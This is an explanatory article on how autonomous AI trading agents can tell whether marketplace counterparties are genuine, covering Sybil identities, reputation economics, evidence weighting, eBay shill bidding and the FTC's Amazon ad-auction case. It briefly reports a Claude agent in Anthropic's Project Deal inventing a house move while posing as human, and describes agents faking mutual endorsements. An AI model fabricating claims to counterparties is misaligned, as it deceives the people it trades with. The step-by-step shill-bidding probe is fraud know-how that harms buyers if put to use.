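# How autonomous AI agents should judge whether marketplace counterparties are genuine

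## What an agent needs to know about the other side

An AI agent is a program that runs a large language model in a loop. It plans a step towards a goal, acts through tools such as a web browser or a payment account, observes the result and plans again. Some agents now compare shops, haggle over second-hand goods, buy data from other programs and hire people for errands. An agent's principal is the person or firm it acts for, and its counterparty is whoever is, or appears to be, on the other side of a deal.

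Principals differ in how much they leave to the agent. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in this kind of commerce, distinguishes four levels. At the first, the agent gives advice and a human acts on it. At the second, the agent carries out types of transaction that a human has approved beforehand. At the third, it trades freely within a policy and humans review the results from time to time. At the fourth, nobody reviews individual transactions. An agent at either of the top two levels must judge for itself in each deal whether the counterparty is what it appears to be, often with little more to go on than a name, a listing, a score and some messages.

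### A market of known colleagues

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which that problem hardly arose. In December 2025 the company recruited 69 of its own employees, gave each a budget of $100, and had its model Claude interview them about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each person's answers became the instructions for a Claude agent that traded for them. For a week the agents posted listings and negotiated on Slack without asking the employees for approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods in person.

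Every agent in Anthropic's experiment represented a colleague whom the organisers knew. No colleague had two agents in the same market, and all had agreed to go through with the exchange. Anthropic notes that it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. The experiment is therefore good evidence that agents can find matches and agree on prices, but it provides almost no evidence about how they deal with fake counterparties.

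Whether a counterparty will carry out a deal can depend on facts that never come up in the conversation. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel but honoured the deals from only one run. Another run used the same model for every agent and represented the same people under much the same conditions, but its deals were not binding and nothing was delivered.

### What "genuine" means

A counterparty is genuine when it exists and is who it claims to be, acts independently of the platform and of the other parties shown, and intends and is able to perform. An agent needs to check all three conditions. People often also ask whether the counterparty is human, but this definition deliberately does not require that.

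Evidence on one of these questions is little help with the others. A cryptographic signature shows that whoever holds a certain key sent a message but, as Mao and colleagues point out, it doesn't show what the sender can do or what its principal has authorised. *Anduin* (2026), which proposes a rating system for agent marketplaces, similarly argues that credentials, the signed statements that an issuer makes about a party, attest to identity and not to the quality of the service. Valid keys also don't show that parties are independent, since one owner can hold any number of them.

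Project Deal also shows why the fourth question often does not matter. One employee's agent offered a free day with her dog. In the discussion that followed, an agent excused a late reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new place, and mentioned a chair it now had there. No move had happened, and Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a human online. The deal still went through, and the people and the dog met. This counterparty would have failed a test of whether it was human, but it represented a real colleague who kept the bargain.

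Such inventions can be harmful. Anthropic treats them as a risk for any market without further safeguards, and an agent that makes up a house move might also make up the condition of a bicycle. A false claim about the bicycle affects whether the buyer gets what was agreed, so it matters regardless of whether a person or an AI makes it. Whether the counterparty is human matters in its own right when the job requires a person, for example when an agent hires someone to collect a parcel.

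Four kinds of fake party recur in the cases.

| Fake party | What it is | What is false about it |
|---|---|---|
| Shill | A bidder who bids for the seller to raise the price, with no wish to buy | Independence and intention |
| Sybil identities | Several accounts that look independent and have one controller | Independence |
| Platform-made participant | A bid, buyer or profile that the marketplace itself generates | Existence as a separate party |
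| Impostor shop | A site or account that trades under another firm's name | Identity, and usually performance |

A check that catches one kind of fake counterparty can miss another. A shill may be a real person with a passport and years of good feedback. Sybil sellers may deliver everything they sell, but they mislead a buyer who compares five offers without knowing that all five come from the same seller. If the platform invented a participant, the platform also holds the records that would expose it.

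### One controller, many names

The standard analysis of multiple identities, Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), predates language models. It concerns peer-to-peer networks, which store copies of a file on several strangers' computers so that no single failure destroys it. If one computer poses as all of those strangers, the copies give no protection. Douceur distinguished the entity (the actual machine or owner) from the identity (what others see of it), and noted that most earlier research had made identities persistent and hard to forge without asking whether two identities belonged to different entities.

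A participant can learn about an identity from a trusted authority, from its own tests, or from other participants. Douceur showed the limits of the last two sources when the first is missing. The participant's own tests must require effort that one entity could not make twice, such as solving a hard computational puzzle in a short time. Even then, an attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can pass as ten participants. If the tests do not all run at the same moment, the attacker can pass as any number of participants by reusing the same resources for one identity after another.

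Relying on other participants is worse. Suppose a newcomer is admitted once ten accepted members vouch for it. An attacker who controls ten accepted names can then admit as many more as it likes. If 1,000 honest members do not coordinate their tests, even an attacker with the resources for only one name can get 100 identities accepted. It persuades 100 separate groups of ten, one after another, using a different name each time. Douceur concluded that without a central authority the attack is always possible, except under assumptions about equal resources and coordination that no large system meets.

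Reviews are a form of vouching, and a single agent can fake them. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that registers many identities, which endorse one another and build up clean histories. Another agent vetting one of these identities sees a widely used counterparty with many satisfied customers, and any honest warning gets lost among the endorsements. The report cites Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, or nearly ninety agents per person. Not all of these agents need be deceptive, but the number of accounts on such a site is not a reliable measure of how many independent opinions it holds.

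Douceur's remedy for one entity posing as many is an authority that certifies one identity per entity. In an online market, the platform usually fills that role, but this helps only as long as the platform gains nothing from duplicate accounts.

### Why cheap new names weaken reputation

An owner can also use names one after another, dropping each when its reputation goes bad. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models this as a repeated game. In each round, players meet in random pairs and choose to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two cheats earn nothing. When a cheat meets a cooperator, the cheat earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can look up a name's history. After each round, a share α of the players leaves and newcomers replace them.

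When names are permanent, punishing whoever cheated in the previous round is enough to keep everyone cooperating, apart from occasional mistakes. When new names are free, that threat fails because a cheat can return as a newcomer. Cooperation then survives if newcomers "pay their dues", meaning that established players cheat them some of the time. This discourages cheats from starting over, but it also hurts honest newcomers. The average payoff falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the share of players who leave each round, or to about 0.95 when a tenth leave. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement does substantially better in a large population with a small rate of mistakes. In this sense, distrust of strangers is a result of free new names rather than a failure of judgment.

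They considered charging an entry fee for each name, which deters cheats but also shuts out honest players with little to spend. They also considered having an intermediary issue each person a single pseudonym per market, using a cryptographic method that keeps the intermediary from learning which pseudonym belongs to whom.

The result means that a clean but empty record tells an agent very little. A long good record is stronger evidence, though perhaps weaker than it seems. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, point out that a better reputation brings a seller more business, and so more to steal. In one of their calculations, a seller earns a fee of 6% on the business entrusted to it, could run off with 70%, and values income in the next period at 90% of income now. At a constant volume, all its future fees are worth 0.06/(1 − 0.9), or 60% of one period's business,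 which is less than the 70% it could steal now. If reputation also changes slowly, the temptation to cheat grows as the record improves. A deposit that the seller loses if it cheats can reverse this, but it also makes honest trade more expensive.

### Updating the odds

No single observation settles whether a party is genuine, so an agent has to combine several. It starts with the base rate, which is the share of fakes in the market, and writes it as odds of genuine to fake. Each sign has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a fake party is to show it than a genuine one. The agent multiplies the fake side of the odds by the likelihood ratio of every sign it sees.

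Suppose nine sellers in ten are genuine, so the odds that a seller is genuine start at 9 to 1. One seller's account is a few days old, and new accounts are four times as common among fake sellers as among genuine ones. The odds become 9 to 4, and the probability that the seller is genuine falls from 90% to 9/13, or 69%. Then the seller asks for payment outside the platform. If fake sellers are also four times as likely to ask for this, and account age doesn't affect the chance of the request within either group, the odds become 9 to 16 and the probability falls to 36%.

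Of thirteen sellers with a new account, nine (69%) are honest newcomers. An agent that refuses all thirteen avoids four fakes but raises nine false alarms, where it judges a genuine seller to be fake.

The starting odds that a counterparty is genuine matter as much as the signs it shows, and an agent has to get those odds from outside the deal. Studies of shill bidding provide some estimates for auctions. On ERC-8004, a public registry of AI agents, *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers as Sybils (fake identities), depending on the blockchain. If the starting odds are even, one sign that is four times as likely to come from a fake counterparty as from a genuine one lowers the probability that the counterparty is genuine to 20%.

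Now suppose the second sign is that the seller has no reviews. This may also be four times as common among fakes, but accounts a few days old seldom have reviews, whoever owns them. Both signs result from the account being new, so counting both would count one fact twice. When signs have normally distributed errors with correlation ρ, k of them are worth k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) builds on this result. At a correlation of 0.9, two equal signs are worth 1.05 independent ones. In the example, the probability that the seller is genuine would fall from 69% to about 68%, rather than to the 36% that two independent signs would give.

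Some language models can weigh reports correctly if they are told how much the reports depend on each other. Shao and colleagues gave models puzzles with a hidden yes-or-no fact and two sources, each of which sent three reports that were right 65% of the time. The prompt stated how strongly the reports from one source depended on each other. Three agreeing reports should count as three if their errors are independent, but as only one if they are fully dependent. Claude Opus 5.5 and gpt-6.1-sol weighed the reports almost exactly right at every level of dependence. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, treated three fully dependent reports as 2.9 independent ones. An instruction to count each source once corrected Haiku's error in that case, but it made the two stronger models less accurate when the reports were independent, because they then discarded good evidence.

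The problem is harder in a marketplace, where nobody states how the reports depend on each other. Opus got the exact answer in all 998 puzzles when it had the exact figures, but in only 319 when Shao and colleagues replaced them with a verbal description. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves more generally that no method that reads only the reports can always tell copies of one observation from independent ones, since both can produce the same text. In the paper's experiments, a language model wrote up to 32 reports from a single piece of evidence. A method that treated the reports as independent gave a range containing the true value 94% of the time with one report, but 26% of the time with 32.

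Similar wording is a poor guide to how many independent sources are behind a set of reports. In Bara's tests, a filter that merged similar-looking reports responded strongly to changes in style but barely to a fourfold change in the number of real sources. An agent reading forty glowing reviews learns more from who paid for the product, and from which account, than from rereading the reviews.

### When to trade

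Whether to trade depends on the possible gain and loss as well as the probability that the other party is genuine. If a deal with a genuine party gains the principal G and a deal with a fake loses L, trading is profitable on average when that probability exceeds L/(G + L). With a gain of 10 and a loss of 40, the threshold is 80%. The seller with the new account, at 69%, falls below it. Over thirteen such sellers, the agent would gain 90 from the nine honest ones and lose 160 to the four fakes.

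Escrow reduces the loss from dealing with a fake, because a third party holds the payment until the buyer confirms delivery. The principal still loses some time and trouble, but not the price. If the loss falls to 5, the threshold falls to 33%. The same thirteen sellers now bring gains of 90 and losses of 20. Even a seller who has shown both independent signs, with a 36% chance of being genuine, is just worth dealing with. Limiting the loss lets the agent accept a less certain seller without learning anything more about whether that seller is genuine.

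Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who shipped goods to established buyers immediately but waited for a newcomer's cheque to clear. Waiting delayed an honest newcomer's purchase by a few days, whereas a refusal would have prevented it.

If escrow costs 1 per deal, the gain drops to 9, the loss rises to 6 and the threshold rises to 40%, which rules out the seller at 36%. For very small purchases, *Anduin* observes that paying someone to evaluate an escrowed service may cost far more than the fraction of a cent at stake. Escrow also requires someone to decide whether the goods arrived as promised. In one scheme that Mao and colleagues describe, a separate evaluator agent makes that decision and so becomes a target itself, which means the buyer also needs to know whether the evaluator is genuine. Checking identities and records costs money too, and *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*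 (2026) predicts that verification will appear first in relationships where the sums are large or the deals frequent.

The threshold also applies to each deal separately. An agent that risks at most 5 on any one counterparty can still lose 50 to one owner using ten names, so it needs a limit on its total exposure to counterparties that may share an owner. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to treat unknown counterparties as untrusted by default and to decide in advance which ones their agents may deal with, at what stakes, after what checks, and when to withdraw.

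Escrow does not protect against a shill. The seller is real and the goods arrive as described, so the escrow agent releases the money. The principal loses by overpaying, and only a limit on the price can contain that loss.

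## Shill bidding on eBay and other auction sites

eBay offers proxy bidding, so buyers don't have to follow an auction as it runs. eBay's *Automatic bidding* page explains that a buyer enters the highest price they are willing to pay, and the site raises their bid in steps, by just enough to keep them in the lead. The maximum stays hidden, and the winner pays about what the runner-up offered. The format is therefore close to a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

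Suppose an agent enters a maximum bid of $80 for a ticket, the next-highest bidder stops at $39, and bids rise in steps of $1. The agent gets the ticket for $40, but if the seller opens another account and bids $70, the agent pays $71. The seller gains $31, and to the agent the shill bid looks like a bid from a real buyer. Shilling works best when there are few real buyers, because the gap between the two highest maximum bids is then usually wide. *Shill Bidding and Information in eBay Auctions* (Ingebretsen Carlson and Wu, 2022) cites an average of only 2.7 buyers per eBay auction.

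### Finding the hidden maximum

The seller's risk is bidding too much and winning the ticket back. Engelberg and Williams (2009), in *eBay's proxy bidding*, described a strategy that reduces this risk, which they called "Discover-and-Stop". It relies on a detail of eBay's pricing that Herzog (2014), in *Shill Bidder's Behavior in a Second-Price Online Auction*, sets out. If a new bid falls short of the leader's maximum by a full step or more, the price becomes the new bid plus one step. If it falls short by less than a step, the price becomes the maximum itself. In the ticket example, the seller could proceed like this:

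1. With the price at $40, the seller's other account bids $50. The price goes to $51, a full step above the bid, so the agent's maximum is at least $51.
2. The account bids $60 and then $70. The price goes to $61 and then $71.
3. Many people choose round numbers, so the seller guesses that the maximum is $80 and bids $79.50. The price goes to $80 instead of $80.50, which means that the maximum is exactly $80.
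4. The seller stops, and the agent wins at the very most it was willing to pay.

If the agent's maximum had been $75.83, the $79.50 bid would have won and the seller would have been left with an unsold ticket. Setting an odd maximum therefore offers a little protection, but changing the auction rules offers more. On ricardo.ch, a Swiss auction site, the price rises only to the highest losing bid and the earlier bidder wins a tie, so the price never reveals the leading bidder's maximum.

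Engelberg and Williams estimated that sellers or their accomplices place 1.39% of all eBay bids in this way. They inferred this from bidding patterns and did not confirm that any individual bidder was a shill. An honest buyer who raises their bid in small steps and happens to stop when a shill would can produce the same pattern.

They also tried the strategy on 30 pairs of Chicago Cubs baseball tickets, placing shill bids on one ticket from each pair in the last five minutes of its auction. The tickets that sold this way averaged $76.65, against $73.79 without shilling. But by Herzog's account, they accidentally became the highest bidder in 16 of 46 attempts and won 7 of the 30 auctions. An extra $2.86 on each of the other 23 sales comes to about $66, less than the price of one ticket. Unless a seller can relist the unsold tickets cheaply, the strategy isn't very profitable.

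### How common shills are

An agent needs a base rate for shill bidding to discount rival bids, and the published estimates for auctions differ by a factor of about 65. *How Serious is Shill Bidding in Online Auctions?* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2020) gives the high estimate, using nine months of Toyota listings on eBay Motors from 2008 and 2009.

eBay hid all but the first and last characters of most bidders' names, so the researchers first had to work out which bids came from the same person. Feedback ratings remained visible and changed slowly, by 0.12 points a day on average among bidders with unmasked names. Two masked bidders with matching characters therefore counted provisionally as one person if their ratings differed by less than that per day. The researchers then split up any group whose members had different bidding habits. When they tried the procedure on 1,691 bidders whose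 full names they knew, it identified 1,369 correctly, or 81%.

Next, Chen and colleagues scored each bidder on seven measures. They assumed that a shill enters many of one seller's auctions, places a large share of the bids and seldom wins. They also assumed that a shill responds to other bids quickly, raises by small amounts, starts early and stops well before the end. They condensed the seven measures into three scores and sorted bidders into four groups on each score. They classified a bidder as a shill if the bidder was in the most shill-like group on at least two scores. By this rule, 8.85% of bidders were classified as shills, and 22.2% of listings had at least one such bidder.

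Nobody confirmed that any of the flagged bidders were shills. Sorting bidders into groups produces a most suspicious group even in a market without shills, and the researchers chose the number of groups partly by judgment. For one score, one statistical criterion supported eight or more groups and another supported a single group, and the researchers chose four. The figure for listings also depends on how many people bid on each one. If the method had flagged 8.85% of bidders at random, a listing with three bidders would have had a 24% chance of including a flagged bidder.

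Chen and colleagues estimated that shilling raised a car's sale price by 5.5% of its Blue Book value, a standard guide price. Some of that increase may reflect popularity, since a listing that attracts more bidders is more likely both to sell for more and to include a bidder who looks suspicious. In an auction they use as an illustration, a flagged bidder pushed the price of a car up to $520 in $5 steps and then stopped bidding. Later bids raised it to the $1,055 that the winner paid, so a buyer who quit after spotting the pattern might have missed out on the car unnecessarily.

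Small raises are not a reliable sign of shill bidding. Chen and colleagues also describe a field experiment, published by Grether, Porter and Shum in 2015, at the New York and Texas locations of the online used-car auction company Copart. By varying the smallest permitted raise, the experimenters identified seven bidders, all in Texas, as very probable shills, though this was again an inference from behaviour. Those seven usually made large, aggressive raises, apparently to make the auction more exciting, so an index that treats small raises as suspicious would have made them look less like shills.

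Herzog had better evidence because, in late 2013, the auction site ricardo.ch was mistakenly sending users' names, addresses and phone numbers to every visitor's browser, though it didn't display them. Herzog recorded the data for four months and then told the company. Herzog counted a bidder as a shill if their account had the same phone number as the seller's, or the same surname and address. Such bidders took part in 5,799 auctions, or 0.34% of the total.

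These are the closest to confirmed shills in any of the large datasets. A shared address doesn't prove what the bidder intended, but ricardo.ch forbids bids from the seller's household whatever the reason. The figure is a minimum because it leaves out friends who bid from other addresses and anyone who registered with false details, while Chen's method counts everyone who bids like a shill. Toyotas on eBay and general goods on a Swiss site are also different markets, so some of the gap between 0.34% and 22.2% may be real. An agent should not use either number as the base rate for the auction it is in.

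Herzog also used the matched accounts to test a published shill score similar to Chen's. The test covered only sellers already known to shill, where the score should work best. Accusing the top-ranked bidder on each seller's auctions caught 215 shills (15.1% of the shills) and wrongly accused 1,040 honest bidders (1.8% of the honest bidders). Shills were about eight times as likely as honest bidders to rank top, so a top rank is quite a strong sign of shilling, but only 17% of the accusations were right because honest bidders were far more numerous. At the same rates, fewer than 3% would be right in a market where one bidder in 300 is a shill. A quarter of the shill bids on ricardo.ch matched none of the known strategies, even when those were loosely defined.

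In a laboratory experiment, researchers know which bids come from the seller. Ingebretsen Carlson and Wu recruited 180 students in Barcelona and put them in markets of one seller and four buyers. Each seller sold two identical items in consecutive one-minute auctions. In some markets the seller could also bid in the second auction, and did so about three times in four. Prices in those markets were about 27% higher than in markets where sellers could not bid. Sellers placed more bids than buyers did, and their opening bids were earlier and lower. About 44% of sellers made their final bid in the last five seconds, compared with 65% of buyers. Sellers were therefore about 1.6 times as likely as buyers to stop before then, so stopping early is only a weak sign that a bidder is the seller. The buyers, who saw bids without names, reacted to the seller's bids just as they did to one another's.

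Courts occasionally confirm shill bidding, but few cases get that far. The legal news service Out-Law reported that the former owner of a New York auction gallery and two former employees pleaded guilty in a case over shill bids on eBay.

### What the bidder sees and what the platform sees

| | A single bidder can see | Only the platform can see |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bidding | A masked name and a rating | Full name, address, phone number and IP address |
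| How they bid | The timing and size of visible bids, and who won | The hidden maximums |
| Links to the seller | The same masked name losing again and again in this seller's auctions | Accounts with the seller's contact details or internet connection |
| Reactions | How a rival answers the agent's own bids | How bidders respond when the site changes the minimum raise |

The left-hand column gets shorter if the seller hides every bidder's name, as eBay allowed in Chen's data. Most of the conclusive evidence is in the right-hand column, and a buyer's agent can't obtain it.

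eBay tells members that they don't need to report suspected shills, because it has its own systems for monitoring bids. Whether a platform acts on what it finds is another question. On ricardo.ch, 45% of the matched bidders had shilled in more than one auction, which under the site's rules should have got them barred. By the end of the study, ricardo.ch had suspended or closed only 10% of the matched bidders' accounts, some perhaps for other reasons. Auction sites usually take a percentage of the final price, and in Engelberg and Williams's model eBay earned more with shilling than without it.

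### When a price limit is enough

The agent often doesn't need to know who the shills are. Suppose the ticket's value is private, meaning it depends only on what the principal would get out of it, and nothing another bidder knows would change it. The agent enters the full $80 the ticket is worth. If the best rival bid is above $80, the agent could win only by paying more than the ticket is worth. If the best rival bid is $60, the agent wins at about $60, and a lower maximum would not have reduced the price but could have lost the auction.

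None of this depends on whether the rival bidder is real. A shill can reduce or eliminate the principal's savings, but can't leave the principal worse off than if the agent hadn't bid.

The right limit may be lower than the item's value, though. If another shop sells the same ticket for $60, the agent shouldn't bid more than that. An upcoming auction can also lower the limit, but the laboratory buyers bid too much in the earlier of their two auctions. In theory, with four buyers and no shilling, each should have bid two-thirds of their value in the earlier auction, and somewhat more if they expected a shill in the later one. They bid as if they expected the seller to bid about 46 in the later auction, on a scale of 0 to 100. The sellers' actual average was 27, counting those who didn't bid. Fear of shills raised prices in the earlier auction by about 17%, although no seller could bid in it.

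An agent can also protect itself by entering its limit in the last few seconds, which leaves a shill no time to probe for it. *The effects of proxy bidding and minimum bid increments*, a mathematical study of eBay's rules, supports late bidding against people who raise in small steps, but finds that delay is otherwise a disadvantage. In Chen's data, suspected shills were less common among late bidders, even with the timing measures removed from the index, which is evidence against a theory that shills would also move to the last minute. Late bidding no longer helps when a late bid extends the auction, as it does by three minutes on ricardo.ch. eBay has been testing a two-minute extension on some trading cards.

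A bidding limit protects the principal only if rival bids don't influence it. For a painting or a used car, other bidders may know something the agent doesn't, so it can be reasonable to treat their bids as evidence of what the item is worth. Suppose the agent values a painting at $300 from the photographs, sees four rivals bid $400 each, and raises its limit to $380, the average of the five figures. If the seller placed all four rival bids, they contain no information, and the agent may overpay by $80 without exceeding its limit.

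In experiments that Chen and colleagues cite, bidders who were fully aware that sellers could shill became more cautious, and sellers earned less than when shilling was impossible. An agent can be similarly cautious by setting its limit before it looks at the bidding, using sources the seller doesn't control, such as guide prices and fixed-price offers elsewhere. If it gives weight to rival bids, it should discount them for the chance that they are fake or that several come from one owner.

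Fake bids can also mislead an agent that learns from one auction to the next. *Do Not Trust The Auctioneer* (Foscari, Tullii and Perchet, 2026) studies repeated first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid. After each loss, the learner sees either the real winning bid or a shill bid, whichever is higher. The shill bid never changes who wins. Over T auctions, a learner that ignores these reports falls behind the best fixed bid by an amount that grows roughly as T^(2/3). With reliable reports, the shortfall grows only as the square root of T. For 10,000 auctions, leaving out constants, the two shortfalls are 464 and 100. The paper's algorithm achieves the square-root rate if the shill bids are low often enough for the learner to see the real winning bids, but it needs the distribution of shill bids in advance.

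### Auctions in which fake bids do not pay

Some auction rules remove the seller's reason to shill. In *Shill-Proof Auctions*, Komo, Kominers and Roughgarden (2024) worked out which rules do this when a single item is sold to bidders with private values. In their model, each potential bidder may be real or a shill. Real bidders can't tell which of the others are real, but shills can. Shills also see every earlier move and care only about how much the real bidders pay.

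An auction is weakly shill-proof if it has an equilibrium in which the seller doesn't profit from shilling on average. (In an equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy.) It is strongly shill-proof if even a seller who knows exactly what every bidder is willing to pay wouldn't profit from shilling.

Suppose an ordinary ascending auction, also called an English auction, opens at the reserve price, or minimum, that brings the seller the most revenue on average. A shill bid then works like a slightly higher reserve. It earns the seller a little more if the remaining buyer stays in and loses the sale otherwise. Under a standard condition on how buyers' values are distributed, this gamble doesn't pay on average, so the auction is weakly shill-proof. But a seller who knew that the last buyer would go to $80 could safely push the price to just below that, and Discover-and-Stop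 is a way to learn the buyer's limit.

In a Dutch auction, the price starts high and falls until somebody accepts. A shill can only accept, which ends the auction and leaves the seller with the item and no money. Knowing the buyers' values doesn't help the seller avoid this. Komo and colleagues proved that, among auctions that maximise expected revenue and let everyone see every move, only the Dutch auction with a suitable reserve is strongly shill-proof. In any other auction of this kind, a bidder can at some point show interest without ending the auction. Showing interest either raises the price others have to pay or makes the competition look stronger, and for some combination of buyers' values, a seller gains by faking that interest.

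The Dutch auction is harder for honest buyers, who can no longer just bid what the item is worth to them. Because they pay the price they accept, they should wait for it to fall below their value, and how long they should wait depends on the number of rivals. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, a buyer with a value of 80 should accept at 40 against one rival but at 64 against four. A seller who can make the competition look larger before the auction starts can therefore still raise the price. Komo and colleagues leave this possibility out of their model. *Identity-Compatible Auctions* (2025) treats perceived competition as an important channel for manipulation, and Komo and colleagues cite a related result that only a plain fixed price is safe when shills can use that channel.

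The second main result is that an auction that maximises the seller's revenue can have at most two of three properties a buyer's agent might want: each bidder acts only once, bidding one's true value is best whatever the others' values are, and shilling isn't profitable on average.

| Auction, with the best reserve price | Each bidder acts once | True value is the best bid | Shilling does not pay on average |
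|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed bids, winner pays the second-highest | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sealed bids, winner pays own bid | Yes | No | Yes |
| English auction | No | Yes | Yes |

No auction has all three because of how it would have to set the price for a winner who wasn't the last to bid. That price can't depend on later bids, because shills bidding later would choose whatever bids made it highest. It can't depend on the winner's own bid either, because bidders would then submit the lowest bid that still wins instead of their true value. It can therefore depend only on earlier bids. But then anyone who would profit at that price should bid as high as possible, since a higher bid doesn't raise the price, and the item may go to someone who values it less than a later bidder does. An auction that maximises revenue doesn't allow that.

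eBay's proxy system resembles the top row of the table. It lets a buyer name a maximum and leave, and this convenience is what exposes the buyer to shills. A shill who knew every maximum could make each winner pay their full bid. Sitting through the many rounds of an English auction is tedious for a person but costs a software agent little. The agent should remember that the guarantee covers private values only. Where buyers' values are strongly correlated, as they may be for art, Komo and colleagues note that shilling in an English auction may pay after all.

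### One auction with two equilibria

An auction is weakly shill-proof if it has at least one equilibrium without shilling. Komo and colleagues suspected that the same auction might also have an equilibrium with shilling, but had no example. Marsh (2026) constructed one in *Coexistence of Shill-Proof and Non-Shill-Proof Equilibria in a Public Auction*. The example depends on what a buyer believes about a bidder who hasn't acted yet.

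Three bidders, whom I will call the opener, the middle bidder and the last bidder, act in turn. Each is real with probability 1/2.

A real bidder values the item at one of five amounts between 0 and 8.5. The opener can pass, bid low or bid high. After a low opening bid, the middle bidder mainly chooses between offering 3 and offering 3.5. If the offer is 3, the last bidder can take the item for 3.2, which a real bidder does half the time. If it is 3.5, the last bidder can take the item only for 8, which a real bidder does one time in ten. A shill bidding last never takes the item, so paying the extra 0.5 makes sense only if the last bidder is likely to be real.

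In the equilibrium without shilling, a shill in the opening position always passes. A low opening bid therefore comes from a real bidder and carries no information about the last bidder, who is still real with probability 1/2. A middle bidder with a value of 5.1 does better with the lower offer, which is worth 1.575 on average, than with the higher one, which is worth 1.52.

In the other equilibrium, a shill in the opening position bids low when both later bidders are real, and passes otherwise. For a real middle bidder, the probability of a low opening bid from a real opener is 0.4, and the last bidder is real in half of those cases. The probability of a low opening bid from a shill is 0.25, and the last bidder is then always real. After a low opening bid, the probability that the last bidder is real is therefore (0.2 + 0.25)/0.65, or 9/13 (about 69%). At that probability, the cheap offer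 is worth 1.37 and the expensive one 1.49, so the same middle bidder now pays extra.

This change makes the fake bid profitable. When both later bidders are real, a shill in the opening position earns 2.466 on average by passing. Bidding low earns 2.435 if the middle bidder puts the probability at 1/2, and 2.69 if the middle bidder puts it at 9/13. Each belief is correct in its own equilibrium, and the rules, the values and the initial share of shills are the same in both. An agent in the middle position that knew all three would still need to know how sellers in that market behave to interpret the opening bid.

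## Amazon's ad auctions and other platforms accused of inventing a participant

A seller who shills on eBay has to guess the buyer's hidden maximum and may win the item by mistake. A platform that auctions its own advertising space has neither problem, because it receives every bid and calculates the price itself. On 31 August 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, and 22 states sued Amazon over such an auction. The FTC alleges that for more than seven years Amazon secretly raised the prices that over a million brands and sellers paid to advertise in its shop, probably by tens of billions of dollars. Amazon denies deceiving anyone.

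Amazon's ad auctions decide which products appear as advertisements when a shopper searches for something like a phone charger. Advertisers bid on the search term, and the winner pays only if the shopper clicks. Many advertisers leave the bidding to software, so a merchant's AI agent could easily end up bidding in these auctions. Amazon is a real company with real advertising space to sell, but the agent also needs to know whether the competition that supposedly set its price was real.

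### The advertised price and the alleged one

Amazon told advertisers that the winner paid "one cent more than the next highest bidder". It described its auctions as generalised second-price auctions, which search sites use to sell several ad positions at once. In these auctions, each advertiser pays just enough to stay ahead of the next one down. PPC Land, a trade publication that covered the complaint, recounts a February 2024 exchange in which an advertiser's chief executive asked the head of Amazon Ads whether a $5 bid would cost $5 when competitors were bidding between $1.50 and $2. The chief executive was told that someone who bids $2 against a next-best bid of $1 pays $1.01, and then set a bid of $5 on every keyword.

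According to the FTC, Amazon had by then been calculating prices in two stages for years. The first stage produced the ordinary second price. The second stage could raise it to a "soft reserve", which Amazon applied after the auction had a winner and a runner-up. An ordinary or "hard" reserve sets the minimum bid that can win, whereas a soft reserve, as PPC Land explains elsewhere, changes only what the winner pays. The winner pays the soft reserve or the runner-up's bid, whichever is higher, but never more than its own bid.

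Suppose the best rival bid is $6. Leaving aside the extra cent and any adjustment for how relevant each advertisement is, the winner would pay:

| Soft reserve | Price after bidding $10 | Price after bidding $7 |
|---|---|---|
| None, or below $6 | $6 | $6 |
| $8 | $8 | $7 |
| $12 | $10 | $7 |

With no soft reserve, lowering the bid from $10 to $7 saves nothing. With a soft reserve of $12, it saves $3.

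Platforms have an ordinary commercial reason to use soft reserves. Without one, the winner of a second-price auction with a single bid of $4 pays only the hard reserve, however low that is. The dispute is mainly about whether Amazon told advertisers it used soft reserves.

The FTC quotes the executive in charge of Amazon Ads as explaining internally that the second price was a "proxy 2nd price that we calculate", not one set by a real bidder. An Amazon scientist called it an "invented auction participant". The FTC regards these hidden prices as essentially shill bids. They would work better for the seller than the shill bids on eBay, because the invented participant has no account, masked name or bidding history for a buyer to study. It also can't win by mistake, since the price never exceeds the real winner's bid.

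The FTC's main measure of the effect is the share of clicks for which advertisers paid exactly their bid. For Sponsored Products, Amazon's largest ad type, PPC Land reports a share of 4% for five weeks in autumn 2020, between 30% and 40% in 2021, 70% in 2022 and 79.1% in 2024. Internal reports for five weeks in late 2023 show 52% to 64%, so either the rise was uneven or the figures use different measures.

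The economist Gans (2026) points out in *Soft Reserves, Learning and Bid Adjustment in Advertising Auctions* that none of these percentages measures overpayment. An advertiser that pays its full bid of $10 overpays by $4 if the best rival bid was $6, but by only ten cents if it was $9.90. An advertiser that suspects the rule and bids $6.50 against a rival bid of $6 also pays its full bid, but overpays by 50 cents. The 80% figure also covers only auctions that ended in a charge. Gans, who discloses past consulting work for Amazon on unrelated issues, analyses the alleged pricing rule without judging whether the allegations are true.

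### Amazon's reply

Amazon agrees that it uses soft reserves. It says its ranking began to weigh an advertisement's relevance more and its bid less, so relevant advertisements began to win with low bids and good positions sold for less than they were worth. The soft reserve is Amazon's real-time estimate of what a position is worth. Amazon adds that such reserves are common in the industry and that no advertiser pays more than it bid. Since 2018, the page where advertisers set their bids has described the bid as the most they could be charged.

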